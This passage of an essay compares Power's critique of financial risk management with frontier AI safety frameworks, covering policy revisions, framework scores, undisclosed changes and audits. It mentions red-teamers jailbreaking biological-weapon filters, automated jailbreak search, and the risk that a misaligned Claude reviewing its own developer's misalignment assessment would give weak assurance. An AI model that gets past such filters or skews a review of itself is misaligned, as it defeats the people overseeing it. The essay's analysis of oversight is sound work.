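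Lehman had also designed its limits so that senior managers could exceed them. A limit on managers' risk-taking is badly designed if they can raise it themselves, using a formula whose assumptions they choose. ERM in general deserves only part of the blame for this. COSO's framework requires the board to agree to the risk appetite, but a board can agree to a larger one, as Lehman's did. Lehman itself was at fault for having its risk function report to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007, when SEC rules required the function to be independent.

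### Stulz's reply

René Stulz, a finance professor, argues in *Risk Management Failures* (2008) that a large loss can happen even when risk management is flawless, so a loss alone does not show that risk management failed. Risk managers measure and report risks, and senior managers decide which ones to take. Risk management has done its job if the senior managers understood the odds, even if they then lost money.

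*Losses Are Not Failures of Risk Management* (2015), a blog post that supports Stulz, gives the example of a limit that a company expects to exceed in one year out of ten. Even if all its estimates are correct, the company has about a 65% chance of exceeding the limit at least once in a decade, assuming the years are independent.

In the abstract of a 2022 republication, Stulz distinguishes flawed assessments of risk from decisions that were reasonable when managers made them but lost money. Lehman's stress tests and the missing Archstone stake were flawed assessments. Raising the limits was a decision, and Valukas concluded that it was unwise but did not meet Delaware law's very demanding standard for suing a company's officers, which requires a reckless or irrational decision. But the two are hard to separate at Lehman, because managers cannot knowingly accept a risk that their tests leave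 out.

Stulz is closer to Power than this disagreement suggests. He recommends that banks work through scenarios for any credible financial crisis, however unlikely it seems, because past data are a poor guide to such events. He treats this as an improvement to existing risk management, whereas Power wants to rebuild it.

In *Risk management the revealing hand* (2016), Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes give a reason to keep a formal process despite its faults. People tend to overlook important risks and underestimate the ones they notice, particularly when they are confident about a project. Lehman's managers were confident about Archstone, and an organisation without a formal process would rely on such confidence even more.

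### Comparing banks

People study Lehman because it failed, so the case cannot show whether banks with better risk management did better. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested this on more than 70 large US bank holding companies. They scored the strength and independence of each company's risk function, using facts such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with less exposure to extreme losses and higher profitability in the next.

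Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly not associated with better performance.

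These results count against any claim that risk management in banks was useless. They do not prove that a powerful risk officer makes a bank safer, because a cautious bank may both appoint one and avoid dangerous loans. They are also largely irrelevant to Power's complaint about audit trails, because both studies measured the position of the people in charge of risk, and a bank with a well-paid risk officer can still produce a lot of useless paperwork.

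### Ceremonial, weak or overruled

"ERM failed" can mean that it was ceremonial, with staff carrying out procedures that did not deal with the main dangers. Lehman's stress tests were ceremonial in this sense, whatever anyone intended. So was its handling of its limits on total assets. It temporarily moved up to $50 billion of assets off its books at the end of each quarter, when it had to report. The remedy is to find out what each check leaves out, and to drop or redesign those that leave out too much. Adding more checks of the same kind would make things worse.

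It can also mean that risk management was weak because the organisation lacked the people, information or authority to do it. Mikes mentions that Merrill Lynch, another casualty of the crisis, had no chief risk officer. The two statistical studies are most relevant to this kind of weakness, and they support having a senior risk officer who can go directly to the board.

Senior managers may instead have overruled the risk staff. Lehman's risk staff measured how far the firm had exceeded its limits, and managers approved the excess, so better measurement would not have changed that decision. A rule barring managers who want to take a risk from raising the limit on it themselves might have, along with a regulator willing to enforce the limit. Valukas stressed that nobody outside Lehman required it to stay within its limits. Such a rule would also block some risks worth taking, and it depends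 on accurate measurements. At Lehman it would not have restricted the Archstone stake for the first three months, while the stake was missing from the figures.

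## Where the critique fits frontier AI safety frameworks and where it does not

Writers on AI governance cite Power mostly for his work on auditing. *Auditing of AI* (2024) borrows his description of a financial audit as a "ritual of verification", and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses his 1996 work on how auditors make things auditable. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) also draws on *Organized Uncertainty*, and argues that banks, hospitals and public bodies that use AI may lose control of it as they add committees and procedures, partly because outside vendors run the systems. That paper is theoretical and concerns organisations that use AI rather than the developers of the most capable models. Power's 2004 lecture and 2009 essay are closer to the subject of safety frameworks, but AI governance writers appear not to have used them.

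Some people have come to a similar suspicion independently of Power. The online forum post *how valuable are formalized frameworks for safety, risk assessment, etc* asks whether formal risk frameworks prevent failures in other industries or are just "CYA and busywork" (CYA is slang for protecting oneself against blame).

### Pressure on the assessment

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives an unusually frank inside account of how a safety framework can distort a company's judgement. Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023, joined the AI developer Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He is therefore defending his own work when he criticises the old version.

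The old policy paired capability thresholds with required safeguards. The next thresholds concerned weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood that a model that crossed them would need protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought such models might well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree.

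Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections at a lower threshold because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

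Karnofsky does not mention Power, and this pressure differs from the kind Power describes. The accountants in the money-laundering example report too much because only a missed case can hurt them. At Anthropic the pressure was to report too little, because the alarm itself burdened the company. Lehman is a closer parallel, since its staff left the Archstone stake out of the daily risk figure when the results looked unreasonable to them. In both cases, the people who measured the danger worked for the company that a bad result would hurt.

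Karnofsky's complaint about wasted effort is closer to Power's. He argues that safety-minded employees do much of the work that a framework creates and may have to neglect more important things. If they think a requirement is unreasonable, they may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. His main example is security, where the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which would make it harder to steal a very large model. Karnofsky considers these limits a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic underinvested in many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He gives no figures for the time lost.

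But the policy also produced a safeguard. Anthropic built filters to stop jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have got as far without the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort. One commenter on his post estimates that about ten hours' work will jailbreak basically any model, which would hardly delay a serious attacker. Another, whose team got past the filters on biological weapons, estimates that this took around 40 person-hours and says the team's report led to a fix.

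The paperwork also contributed to safety, as the pilots' checklist did. Anthropic wrote a public report on why it believed the new protections met its standard, and Karnofsky says that collecting the material showed where the biggest weaknesses were. When staff later proposed changes to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the changes in the next update.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

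On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The measures that would keep AI safe became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic set out its own plans in a "roadmap" of goals it considers ambitious but achievable. It also began to publish regular reports on the risk from its models. Karnofsky expects these reports to be easier to write honestly now that an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers such drastic consequences.

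Critics replied in the comments that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. One said that Anthropic employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and compared the revision to a website that promises never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them. Karnofsky answered that the old policy always allowed for revision, and that Anthropic could hardly change it at will, since he had been pushing for this change since February 2025.

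The critics still have a valid objection, because Karnofsky's reasoning could excuse dropping almost any commitment that matters. A commitment that is hard to keep creates pressure to misjudge the danger. The alternative is to keep the consequence but let someone who would not bear it assess the danger. Version 3.0 goes part of the way by providing for outside review of the risk reports, but it requires this only for extremely capable models. Karnofsky explains that impartial reviewers are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the organisations that might do the work and could become major donors to them.

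Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps this structure. In late November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A developer can evidently hold models back without having promised to. But this pause covers only general release, whereas the old promise also covered development. Outsiders also could not have predicted the pause from a published rule.

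### Scores for documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the highest score on each criterion would get 54% overall.

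These low scores are weaker evidence for Power's argument than they seem. The criteria test whether a framework describes a process, so a badly designed process can still score well. Amazon scored highest for protecting its models from theft, at 74%, because it described its security in detail over nearly three pages. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with excellent safeguards but a short document would score poorly. The scores mostly measure auditability, meaning how much an outsider could check, rather than effectiveness.

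Stelling and colleagues' findings on audit are more relevant to Power's critique. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, with 50%, because its framework is covered by the company's independent internal auditors. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors would examine the risks and safeguards themselves or only check that staff had followed procedure. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could have found full compliance even if the filters failed to stop jailbreaks.

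No developer had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without one, even an auditor who wanted to judge the safeguards would have little basis for doing so.

### Changes that developers did not list

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) cites Power's *The Audit Society* for the idea that auditability depends on how organisations keep their records. Zhu followed 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Zhu classed a change as "material" if it altered, for example, who had to act, how firm the obligation was or what would trigger it, and asked whether someone reading only the developer's account of the revision would learn of each change.

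xAI published no account of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes, and the developers did not fully identify 64% of them. If mentioning the general kind of commitment that changed counts as identifying the change, the figure falls to 30%.

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 shows how the two measures work. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate counts both the partly announced and the unmentioned changes, giving 58 of 86, or 67%. The lenient rate counts only the unmentioned changes, giving 31%. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped the implied promise to pause, but did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The rate gives both changes the same weight, although the first matters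 far more.

| Revision | Material changes | Not fully identified | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
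| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

When Zhu collected the documents in September 2026, the latest version listed for each developer was still current, except Anthropic's, which had reached version 3.4. xAI's latest version dated from June.

Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers failed to fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu thinks this fits the theory of decoupling, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Decoupling usually refers to a gap between formal structure and practice. Zhu examined a narrower gap, between each framework and the developer's description of its changes, which cannot show whether staff follow the framework.

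The study has other limits. Zhu was the only human coder, and Anthropic's Claude models did the remaining coding, which is a possible conflict of interest because Anthropic is one of the companies studied. When two of these models coded which changes were announced, their agreement with Zhu's final codes was below the level researchers normally require for even tentative conclusions, though the overall rates they produced were similar. The strict rate also falls from 64% to 49% if Zhu counts sections of a framework instead of single commitments. There are no comparable figures for other industries. Anyone willing to spend the time can also find the changes by comparing the published versions.

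### What the law requires

California and the European Union now rely on these frameworks. According to Zhu, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their framework at least once every 12 months. Each time they update it, they must explain in a changelog how and why it changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

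Neither text requires developers to list every commitment they changed, and Zhu proposes adding this requirement. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law. A complete list would be one more record, but a useful one, because it would show readers which promises a developer had weakened, though not whether any safeguard worked.

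SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer or vaguer ones, much as university teachers in Power's lecture wrote blander references to avoid complaints. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. Most of that wording predates the fines, so the fines can't be its main cause.

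### One company's limit and everyone's risk

Power objected that ERM reduces risk appetite to a fixed sum of money. This objection fits AI safety frameworks poorly because they barely quantify risk appetite at all. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that combined the severity of a harm with the probability its developer would accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not state how likely such harm would have to be for OpenAI to stop.

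Power's objection about connections between organisations fits much better. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had equally dangerous models without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI's current framework has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one about risk relative to competitors in version 3.0 of its framework.

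Suppose five developers have models that could help someone build a weapon, and all five filter the answers. The chance of a successful attack is 1% a year. Then one developer removes its filter, and the chance rises to 10% because attackers switch to that model. Each of the other four can now correctly calculate that removing its own filter would add very little risk. If all four remove their filters and the first developer then restores its own, the chance stays close to 10%, since attackers still have four unfiltered models. Each company that removed its filter after the first could truthfully report that it was adding almost no risk.

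Anthropic has made a related argument without drawing on Power's work. Karnofsky says that no voluntary policy at one company could keep the overall risk low, and that a company that stopped alone might encourage its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on those who build AI and the societies that govern it. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI, but it could still be true.

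Before 2008, banks could not easily see how many others depended on the same lenders. Power hoped that planning across organisations would reveal such hidden connections. AI developers already know that they depend on one another, and some cite this in their frameworks as a reason to relax their own safeguards. No one has the authority to hold every developer to the same limit.

### More risk management, or better tests

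Many AI researchers want developers to adopt more of the established risk management that Power criticised. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose the model that Stelling and colleagues used for their criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that new safety practices at AI developers often fit badly with established risk management or may undermine it. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the frameworks fall below the basic standards of mature fields. It adds that those fields face much smaller disasters than human extinction, and that the systems they assess cannot subvert the assessment.

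Some of what these researchers want is compatible with Power's criticism. Stelling and colleagues looked for a senior executive in charge of risk and found a detailed description of such a role only at Anthropic. Studies of banks in the financial crisis give some support to having such an executive, but there is no such evidence for longer documents.

Power's critique may or may not apply to internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that a developer's own auditors examine its models, the systems built around them and its governance, partly to meet the EU Code's requirements on responsibility for risk. But it leaves to future research how auditors would assess tests of a model's behaviour or the governance of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Until researchers work this out, auditors will find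 it easier to confirm that a test took place than to confirm that it would have detected a dangerous model.

Outside auditors are more independent, but they may have the same difficulty. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) covers reviews of whether a developer follows its own framework. Such a review could expose a company that ignored its rules, but it would pass a company that followed weak ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more ambitious. Like Power, it warns against box-ticking, and it recommends that auditors combine standard evidence with professional judgement. Because audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, it also recommends either unusually deep access or an explicit statement of which deceptions an audit does not cover. Access matters most for getting beyond records, because auditors who cannot attack the filters themselves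 can only check the test reports.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also expects auditors to rely heavily on automation, because the AI industry is growing much faster than finance did. In *Auditability in the digital age*, Power warns about opaque algorithms in auditing generally, but at least one AI developer already has its own model review its work. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of whether its models are dangerously misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. If Claude is itself dangerously misaligned, its approval is weak evidence that the assessment is correct.

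However, people can check some automated work by its results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a system that searches for jailbreaks automatically. Anthropic compared the system with its bug bounties, which paid outsiders to find jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or beat all the participants combined, and Anthropic reported in October that it had met this goal. People can confirm that a jailbreak gets through the filters without understanding how the system found it. The comparison cannot reveal jailbreaks that both the system and the participants missed, and Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself. An outside auditor with access to the filters could repeat the test.
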